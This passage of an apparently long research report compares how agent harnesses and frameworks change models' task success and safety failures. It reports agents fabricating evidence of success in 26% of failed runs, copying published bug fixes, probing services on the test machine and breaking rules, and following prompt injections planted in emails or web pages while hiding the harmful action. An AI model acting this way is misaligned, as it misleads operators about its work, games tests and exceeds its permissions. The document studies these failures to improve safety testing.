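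On the two prompts that were the same in both frameworks, attacks succeeded in 5 of 10 tests in AutoGen and 7 of 10 in CrewAI. Both of CrewAI's additional successes were with Nova Pro. One of the prompts asked for a student's details, which the paper elsewhere describes as a baseline request for legitimate data. Ten tests per framework are far too few to establish that the frameworks differ.

The systems also organized their agents differently. In AutoGen, an agent handed over the whole conversation, and specialists could transfer work to one another. In CrewAI, the coordinator kept control and assigned subtasks. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen's agents recognized more attacks because they saw the full conversation and had to choose each transfer. This is plausible, but they did not test it by using the same design in both frameworks. In an earlier test they cite, Unit 42, a security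 research team at Palo Alto Networks, gave both frameworks the same instructions, models and tools, and found that most of the risks did not depend on the framework.

### Three frameworks that made little difference

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that frameworks can matter little. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, they ran six models on 580 scenarios in LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara. For each scenario, all three frameworks received the same system prompt, tools and user request through a common interface. The table shows average scores across six kinds of work, such as email and customer service.

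| Model | LlamaIndex | LangChain | Vectara | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 73.8 | 71.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 3.7 |

Naik and colleagues conclude that the framework changes a model's score by at most 2 to 3 points. DeepSeek's gap was slightly larger, at 3.7 points, but with 580 scenarios, differences this small could easily be chance, and a large average effect is unlikely. The types of mistake were also similar across frameworks. GPT-5.2 Pro's most common error, leaving out a required tool call, made up about 57% of its failures in all three.

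Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks. That is a reason for caution, but finding the frameworks nearly interchangeable does not obviously favour Vectara. The matched prompts and tools also make this a cleaner comparison than the one between AutoGen and CrewAI.

A more important limitation is that the scores don't separate harmful behaviour from ordinary mistakes. A run passes if the answer is correct and the agent made the expected tool calls, according to a judge model, so forgetting to check a calendar counts as a failure just as obeying an injected instruction would. Only 182 of the 580 scenarios contained a deliberate problem, and many of those were errors or missing data rather than attacks. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence about whether agents work correctly, but weaker evidence about whether they cause harm.

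The tasks were also short, averaging about two rounds of dependent tool calls, so a harness had little chance to drop a rule when summarizing or to load a bad memory.

Averages can also hide larger differences. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 on email tasks in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain, but its averages nearly matched because it did better in LangChain on four of the other five kinds of work. The email gap is probably partly due to chance, since it is one of the largest among many comparisons, but an operator building an email assistant would want to check whether it holds.

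### Thin wrappers and full products

The difference between thin wrappers and full products may reconcile these results. A thin wrapper passes the operator's prompt and tools to the model, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. If two wrappers pass on the same prompt and tools, the model receives nearly the same input and should behave similarly. A full product such as Codex or Claude Code adds its own instructions, tools, permission rules and ways of managing long conversations, all of which can change the failure rate.

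The results from *Guardian Agent Bench* and Unit 42's test both fit the first half of this explanation. Naik and colleagues also provide a check within a single framework, LlamaIndex. They added guardrails that reviewed each tool call before it ran and sent back corrections. Scores rose by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model, more than most models gained or lost by changing frameworks. With Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused two of 429 successful ones to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both powered the guardrails and judged the results, which may have inflated the gain.

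*ClawsBench* compared OpenClaw with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, using the same models, tasks and added instructions. With the full instructions, unsafe-action rates in Claude Code and Codex were within 3 percentage points of those in OpenClaw, so full products can evidently behave similarly on some tasks. But the test could have missed a moderate difference, because each rate comes from about 120 trials on 24 safety tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw runs from 0 to 15%.

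GPT-5.4 also behaved differently in the two harnesses in ways this rate does not capture. When a simulated service warned that authentication was disabled, the model refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs but proceeded normally in Codex. In Codex it also made 1,471 calls that probed services on the test machine, compared with 25 in OpenClaw. Both results fit the audit's finding that GPT-5.4 does more in Codex.

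Gemini CLI was the exception. With the full instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 33% of safety trials in Gemini CLI and 23% in OpenClaw. When Li and colleagues removed ten general rules and kept only the instructions for each service, the rates were 48% and 18%. They attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's fail-open design, in which an action goes ahead unless something stops it. OpenClaw blocks all but six shell commands by default. The ten rules therefore appear to have helped most in the harness with the fewest built-in restrictions.

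So whether a harness is a thin wrapper or a full product is only a rough guide to whether a model will behave differently in another harness. Two products may perform alike when the operator's instructions cover the relevant risks. If a simple chain leaves out part of the request, it may perform very differently from another simple chain, as Gringras found with map-reduce. To predict a difference, an operator would have to compare what each harness passes to the model and which actions it blocks in the given situation.

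Which framework is safer can depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) gave Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI the same model and identical copies of a repository with malicious setup instructions. Claude Code did better on one attack because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to act on anything suspicious it has detected. Copilot CLI did better on a variant that used an untrusted outside address, because its system prompt emphasizes security and the model flagged the address. Averaging the two results could have made the products look equally safe, although each was clearly weaker against one attack.

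## The same model in different frameworks: task failures

Researchers have compared frameworks more often on whether agents finish their work than on whether they cause harm, partly because finished work is easier to check. A coding benchmark, for example, can run automated tests on the agent's work and record a pass or a failure. The pass rate is the share of tasks that pass.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three coding harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. Pass rates for the 21 model-harness pairs ranged from 19% to 45%, but that range reflects differences between models as well as between harnesses. Each row of the table covers a single model.

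| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% | 11 |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 31% | 33% | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29% | 31% | 29% | 2 |

Gemini had the lowest pass rate in MiniSWE but slightly outscored GPT-5 in Terminus2. Kimi and Qwen performed about equally well in all three harnesses. Average pass rates ranged from 30% to 38% across the three harnesses and from 30% to 39% across the seven models, so neither the choice of harness nor the choice of model clearly mattered more.

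One task is worth about one point, and each pair attempted each task once, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance. Gemini's 21-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The models date from 2025, and Zhao and colleagues took 71% of the runs from earlier public data. They also left out runs that ended abnormally, so a harness that often crashed would look better than it should.

The causes of failure varied less than the pass rates. In all 21 pairs, agents failed most often by misusing information they already had, for instance by acting on an unchecked assumption. The decisive mistake typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run, about ten steps before any visible sign of trouble. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, so an operator who relies on the agent's own reports to count failures will miss many of them.

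### Making room in the context window

MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2 differ in too many ways to tell which feature helped Gemini. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) instead compares two configurations of one coding harness, Yuj. The control configuration kept the whole conversation in the model's context and stopped the run when the context window was full.

The other configuration shortened old tool results once the prompt filled half the context window, but always left the newest four intact. It also corrected a few predictable command errors and prompted the model to try something else when the model kept repeating a failing command or rereading files without editing them. The table shows how many tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved out of 169 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

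| Context window in tokens | Control | With shortening and stall handling |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the changes also helped three other models without retuning. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. The advantage disappeared in the largest window, which almost no run filled.

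Much of the gain came from letting the model keep working. In the smallest window, the control runs made 3,280 model calls in total and the other runs made 6,517, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used each call better. It also doesn't separate the effects of the shortening and the stall handling, and each configuration attempted each task only once.

A window of 20,480 tokens is also very small for a current agent. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, which would take up about 80% of that window. Lewis's result applies mainly to small models that people run on their own hardware, though a long enough task will fill a large window too.

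### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the preregistered prediction that a capable model would cope with a poor harness. It used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered each question up to three times in each of three harnesses. One was the ReAct loop described earlier. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools.

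The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst harnesses, excluding runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted. It did not shrink this way on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. Counting the faulty runs as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14.

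The tools also differed. The ReAct harness had a different web tool and no text editor, and Opus did worst in that harness on the harder questions. The other two harnesses had identical tools and improved Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. Better tools may therefore explain much of the gain.

Even between those two harnesses, the better choice depends on the model. On the harder questions, Gemini answered 86% correctly when it planned first and 75% in the three-role harness. But on the easier questions, planning first was clearly Haiku's worst option, at 23%. Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money, so the gaps may differ in products that leave it on.

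### What 50 tasks can detect

The differences are much smaller in other comparisons. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
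| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The harness changed the pass rate by at most 8 points, but with 50 tasks, a real difference of that size is nearly impossible to confirm. An exact paired test uses only the tasks that pass in one harness and fail in the other, because the rest don't show which harness is better. It calculates how likely the split among those tasks would be if each one were a coin toss.

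If the two harnesses get different results on six tasks and all six favour the same harness, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With five such tasks, it is about 6%. The smallest difference that can pass the test is therefore six tasks out of 50, or 12 points. An 8-point gap is a net difference of only four tasks, so it can't pass, however many tasks have different results.

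The test can't rule out a sizeable difference either. Vats and Golev's 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. For Goose and OpenCode with Qwen, which were 2 points apart, the interval runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. Fifty tasks can reveal a gap as large as Gemini's in Zhao and colleagues' table, but finding no gap is weak evidence that the harnesses perform equally.

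The difference in tokens looks much larger, at about 40 times between Goose and OpenCode, but part of it may come from how the harnesses count. Goose's total for Qwen works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, less than the 800 tokens of fixed text that mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's tests, sends with every call. Goose's count may leave out text that it sends repeatedly. Vats and Golev also mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

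### Comparing a new harness with a second run

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so a difference between two harnesses may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. Liu and Han measured both differences. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also ran four of the models on the other 447 tasks, 445 of which they could score.

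On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model changed 26%. No harness was best for every model. On the larger set, eight of the 12 differences between two harnesses on the same model were within 5 points, judging by their 90% intervals. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

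DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results show that a single run can be misleading. On the larger set, its first-round pass rates in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second round, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant if that round had been tested alone. Over both rounds, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

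Liu and Han did find larger effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks than the other two harnesses on the larger set. A likely reason is that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 runs but prompted the model to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit increased its passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, but the gain could still be due to chance.

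With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and by under 2 points on the larger set. An operator who had rejected OpenCode because of the Qwen result would have missed those gains.

The cost of a harness also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. These ratios are more reliable than the 40-fold one because Liu and Han priced each model's tokens from a single list.

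Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point difference about four times in five. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks, so detecting 2.5 points as reliably would take roughly 1,800. Their study is the best evidence that mature coding harnesses often perform alike, but it doesn't rule out small differences on any one model.

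### When a harness discards the model's reasoning

A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to reach that score (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

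ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows the scores and costs for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, at six levels of reasoning effort.

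| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

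In the Standard harness, the model's score depended heavily on the effort setting. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting and cost less than it did in the Standard harness. An operator who had seen only the Standard results might pay for maximum effort in a product that preserves reasoning and gains almost nothing from the extra effort.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model, while the official one was deliberately generic. ARC Prize replied that a common setup allows fair comparisons.

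OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra show that the setup matters a great deal. The Standard score compares models under equal conditions, while the other score is a better guide to a product that preserves reasoning. Neither would be a good guide to a product that runs the model in another company's harness and loses its reasoning at every step, as can happen to GPT models in Claude Code.

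### When extra checks help only the cheaper model

Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, tested a different kind of addition, which Jain calls a behavioral harness. It consists of detailed specifications, examples and tools that check an agent's work as it goes. Coding agents had to build the same web service from a written brief, and half of them also received the harness. A finished service counted as a success only if it passed 178 separate acceptance tests.

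| Model | Extra package | Successes | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | not reported here |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 |
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 |

The package turned Luna, the cheaper model, from an unreliable agent into one that matched Sol's record at a third less cost. It also made Sol cost nearly seven times as much and take nearly three times as long, with no measurable benefit.

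If the package had no effect on Luna, a split as lopsided as 3 successes without it and 10 with it would occur about 0.3% of the time. The evidence that Luna became fully reliable is weaker, because ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The agents with the package also had more information about the task, so the experiment does not show how much the checking itself helped.

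Sol's results seem to fit the idea that stronger models depend less on the harness, but Opus's results in Starace's study do not. Task difficulty may explain both. Sol already passed every test on this task, so no harness could raise its score, while Opus had plenty of room to improve on GAIA's harder questions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may succeed on every task most of the time, or on most tasks every time. Two measures distinguish these cases. Let p_i be the chance that the agent passes task i on one attempt, and suppose that attempts are independent for a given task. Averaged over all tasks,

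pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

pass^k = average of (p_i)^k

The first is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and the second is the chance that all k succeed. The table gives both for k = 5 for three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 80%.

| Agent | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% |
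| Always passes half the tasks, passes the rest 60% of the time | 99.5% | 54% |
| Always passes 80% of the tasks, never passes the rest | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five versions of a patch and keep the best one, but a company whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k, because the agent's other attempts don't help a customer who receives the wrong amount.

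Princeton University's reliability evaluation tests agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on GAIA and on simulated airline customer service. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, and their token use varied widely.

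Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. That is not always a reason to prefer them, since an agent that fails the same tasks every time is also consistent. Most agents in the evaluation handled technical faults well, but some were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. An operator who tests each task with only one wording could therefore overestimate how reliably the agent will serve customers, who phrase their requests differently.

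### From unfinished work to harmful actions

A harness that cuts off replies or discards reasoning can clearly make an agent fail at its task. It may also change how often the agent causes harm, but pass rates don't record harm, so they support that conclusion only by analogy. Unwanted behaviour can even count as a pass. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs, but a benchmark that only ran the tests would have passed any agent whose copied fix worked.

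A change that helps an agent finish its work may also give it more chances to do damage. Lewis's changes nearly doubled the number of model calls, and each extra call is another chance for an unsafe action. In the harness audit, GPT-5.4 completed more work in Codex than in OpenClaw but also broke more rules.

Finding no difference in pass rates also doesn't show that two harnesses are equally safe. Harmful actions can be far rarer than failed tasks, so a test large enough to compare pass rates may be much too small to compare rates of harm. Suppose one harness causes harm in 0.1% of runs and another in 0.2%. An operator would expect fewer than one harmful run from either over 445 tasks.

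## What a model's own failure rate still tells an operator

The experiments so far could support the strong claim that a bare model's failure rate gives an operator no information about an agent built on that model, or only the weaker claim that the rate cannot replace a measurement of the agent itself. If the strong claim were true, published safety scores would be useless for choosing a model to build an agent on.

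### Thirteen models under the same attacks

A public competition gives good evidence that some models fail more often than others inside the same agent. This counts against the strong claim, which assumes that the harness determines nearly everything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models.

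In each scenario, an agent had a legitimate task, and the attacker wrote one piece of the material the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

About 272,000 attack attempts produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

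Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through the screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. The paper says ordinary tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Opus 4.5 (0.6% there, 1.1% in computer use). Its figures show that Gemini was also an exception, with 8.9% in tool use and 16.2% in computer use. Gemini would still have ranked last without the computer-use scenarios. The ranking therefore seems to hold across settings for models that are far apart, but is less dependable for close ones. For example, Opus's 1.1% in computer use is slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate of 1.0%.

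The team also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Opus was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), which had previously been the worst. The success rate depends heavily on which model the attacks had already broken. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen worked on Opus.

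These rankings go out of date quickly. Only 16% of the rerun attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's automated attackers could still break the most robust models.

The percentages are not estimates for deployed products. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The organizers had also asked companies to switch off their filters, and some models received more attempts than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week challenge that targets production agent harnesses, so its results may be closer to what operators face.

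All the attacks in the competition were on agents with tools, not bare models, so the rates show that the choice of model matters when agents share the same harness. *AcademiClaw* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of failure. Six models on one agent benchmark differed by 53 points in how well they stayed within their permitted workspace. An operator can use results like these to choose a model, but they support testing models inside agents and don't show whether a chat test would have ranked the models in the same order.

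### Whether chat scores predict agent scores

To answer that, researchers have to give many models both kinds of test and compare the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same harmful requests about images, with and without tools for examining the image. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by between 2.3 points (GPT-5.4) and 12.6 points (GLM-5V-Turbo), but the models' ranking by that rate hardly changed.

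*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat test with agent benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. The chat test used 50 forbidden prompts, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks. The agent benchmarks included AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent, which measures how well an agent resists injected instructions. The table's correlations for this study adjust for the models' general knowledge. Those for the other two studies come from the published average rates.

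| Study | What it compares | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | Failure to refuse without tools and with tools | 11 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting chat jailbreaks and avoiding harmful agent tasks | 19 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting chat jailbreaks and resisting injections | 21 | 0.21 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Failure to refuse in chat and unsafe tool calls | 5 | −0.1 |

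The correlation is highest when the two tests are most alike. Takehi and colleagues scored written replies to the same requests with the same judge, and their tools could only inspect an image. Both tests behind the 0.72 correlation concern users who ask for something harmful. Injection is a different problem because the user's request is innocent.

The 0.72 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models could not complete the agent test, and if both had been very safe, the interval would include zero. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model can score well. The last row is weak evidence either way, because with five models a correlation near zero could easily be chance.

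A model's score on one kind of failure can be misleading about another. Of 18 models that completed both agent benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on harmful tasks but the second-worst at resisting injections. GPT-4.1-nano was the best at resisting injections but ranked thirteenth on harmful tasks.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* goes further and reports that four agent benchmarks ranked its models no more consistently than chance. That result is not yet safe to rely on. On one benchmark, no attacks succeeded against ten of the 12 models, so it could hardly rank them. On another, the paper reports attack success of 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with the low rates for Claude and GPT models in the competition. Reading that benchmark's security score backwards would produce the same pattern, though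 the paper defends the figures as genuine.

Safety rankings can disagree even when no agent is involved. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) ranked 24 models by their average on nine fixed safety tests, then by how often they refused newly written harmful prompts. The two rankings had almost no correlation (Kendall's tau of −0.016). The correlation rose to 0.670 when two of the nine tests, which measured harmful language in the output instead of refusal, were excluded. Some apparent disagreement between chat and agent scores may likewise come from comparing different failures.

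Averaging several tests into one score makes this problem more likely. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined safety score separates models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good.

The strong claim is therefore false, at least for refusal. An operator worried about customers asking for harmful help can reasonably use chat refusal scores to shortlist models, but those scores are much weaker evidence about an agent that reads strangers' email.

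### Why the bare rate is not a bound

The ranking of models by failure rate can stay the same while the rates change. If tools added ten percentage points to every model's failure rate, the safest model in chat would still be the safest agent, but its chat rate would understate its agent rate by ten points.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the rate of unsafe tool calls was higher than the rate of failed refusals in chat for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, and lower for the other three models, so an operator can't treat the chat rate as either a minimum or a maximum for the agent. The increase can be very large. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), one model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% when the same requests came with an agent's role description, instructions and tool list.

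Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% doesn't give a rate of harm either. In the science-agent tests by Lee and colleagues, most of GPT-6-Luna's replies to direct requests inside DrugAgent were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

### Predicting a seventh model

Even when the harness stays the same, its effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on the next. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, map-reduce changed the safe rates of six models by −15.1, −6.9, +0.9, −6.1, −15.5 and +0.8 points. Suppose an operator knows these results and wants to predict the change for a seventh model. The usual 95% prediction interval is

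m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the mean of the changes (−7.0), s is their standard deviation (7.2), n is the number of models (6) and t is 2.57, the multiplier for a sample of six. The interval runs from about −27 to +13 points. If the seventh model gave safe answers 80% of the time in direct calls, its rate under map-reduce could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 93%.

Gringras reports a narrower interval, 6.4 to 8.1 points, for the average loss. It reflects how much these six models' average might have differed if they had received other questions of the same kind. The prediction interval also covers the differences between models, which are much larger.

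The calculation assumes that the seventh model resembles the six as much as they resemble one another, and that the changes roughly follow a bell curve. Six values are too few to check the second assumption. The calculation also fails for a model with a direct rate above 87%, because the upper end of the interval would exceed 100%. Even if the changes don't follow a bell curve, the change for a seventh model drawn from the same population has a 5 in 7 chance of falling between the lowest and highest already seen, −15.5 and +0.9. Both predictions apply only to this map-reduce chain, these benchmarks and this scoring. Gemini's +0.8 comes from three of the four benchmarks, but leaving it out barely changes the interval.

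The same formula gives a much narrower interval for ReAct, from about −6 to +5 points. That is still too wide to support a claim about rare failures, because an error of a few points is many times larger than a failure rate of 0.1%.

### When a bound carries over

Suppose someone has tested a configuration and found an upper bound of 0.1% on harmful runs. An operator with a different configuration can use that bound only if they have good reason to believe that their failure rate is no higher. The simplest such reason is that the two configurations match in every relevant respect.

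| What must match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including whatever the harness adds | A new source, such as incoming email, can carry prompt injections |
| Tools and their descriptions | The model gains a harmful action to attempt |
| Permissions and later checks | Attempts that used to fail now succeed |
| Run length | Extra steps add chances for harm, and later steps may be riskier |
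| Model version and settings | An update, or a fallback to another model, changes what the agent attempts |
| Scoring | The earlier test may have counted refusals and missed harmful calls |

Changes that only restrict the agent, such as stopping runs earlier or removing a permission, usually leave the bound valid, provided the model does not look for a way around the restriction.

Even a small difference in outcomes between two configurations can allow a large difference in their failure rates. If the two would produce the same outcome in all but a share d of runs, and the tested one fails at rate p, the other can fail at a rate as high as p + d. With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, that is 1.1%, or 11 times the tested rate. In practice, the conditions for a match hold mainly when an operator deploys the same agent again, for instance for a second customer with similar work and the same settings.

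An operator can check whether a new configuration is drastically worse by running the same small set of tasks in the old and new configurations and comparing the results. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the new failure rate. That many runs are enough to catch a jump like GPT-5.2's in DrugAgent, from 2% to 72%, but far too few to confirm a rate of 0.1%. If the true rate had risen to 1%, the test would still show no failures more than a third of the time.

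The test becomes more informative if it also counts blocked attempts, which are usually more common than completed harm. If the share of runs with a forbidden attempt rose from 10% to 30%, a test with 100 runs of each configuration would detect the increase more than nine times in ten. The operator would then know that the new configuration depends more on its permissions to prevent harm, even if no harm had happened yet.

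### What testing every configuration costs

To show at 95% confidence that a configuration causes harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs, an operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing 20 configurations would take about 60,000 runs. Jain's coding agents cost from about $0.27 to $2.68 per run, so the model calls would cost between $16,000 and $161,000. Someone also has to build the tasks and score the results, and start again with each new model version.

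The 60,000 is a minimum because a configuration can meet the target and still fail the test. A configuration with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. After one failure, the operator would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same bound.

The second reason is that 95% confidence applies to each configuration separately. If all 20 had a true rate of exactly 0.1%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck. For 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once, each configuration needs about 6,000 clean runs, or 120,000 in total.

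Spreading 3,000 runs evenly over the 20 configurations would cost much less, but it would only measure their average failure rate. If no run failed, the upper bound on that average would be 0.1%. One configuration could still cause harm in 2% of its runs while the other 19 caused none.

### Testing on a few representative harnesses

Developers cannot test every harness, because they don't know what their customers will build, and customers change their agents without telling the developers. It is more realistic to ask developers to test each model in a few common harnesses and publish the results with the prompts, tools and permissions they used.

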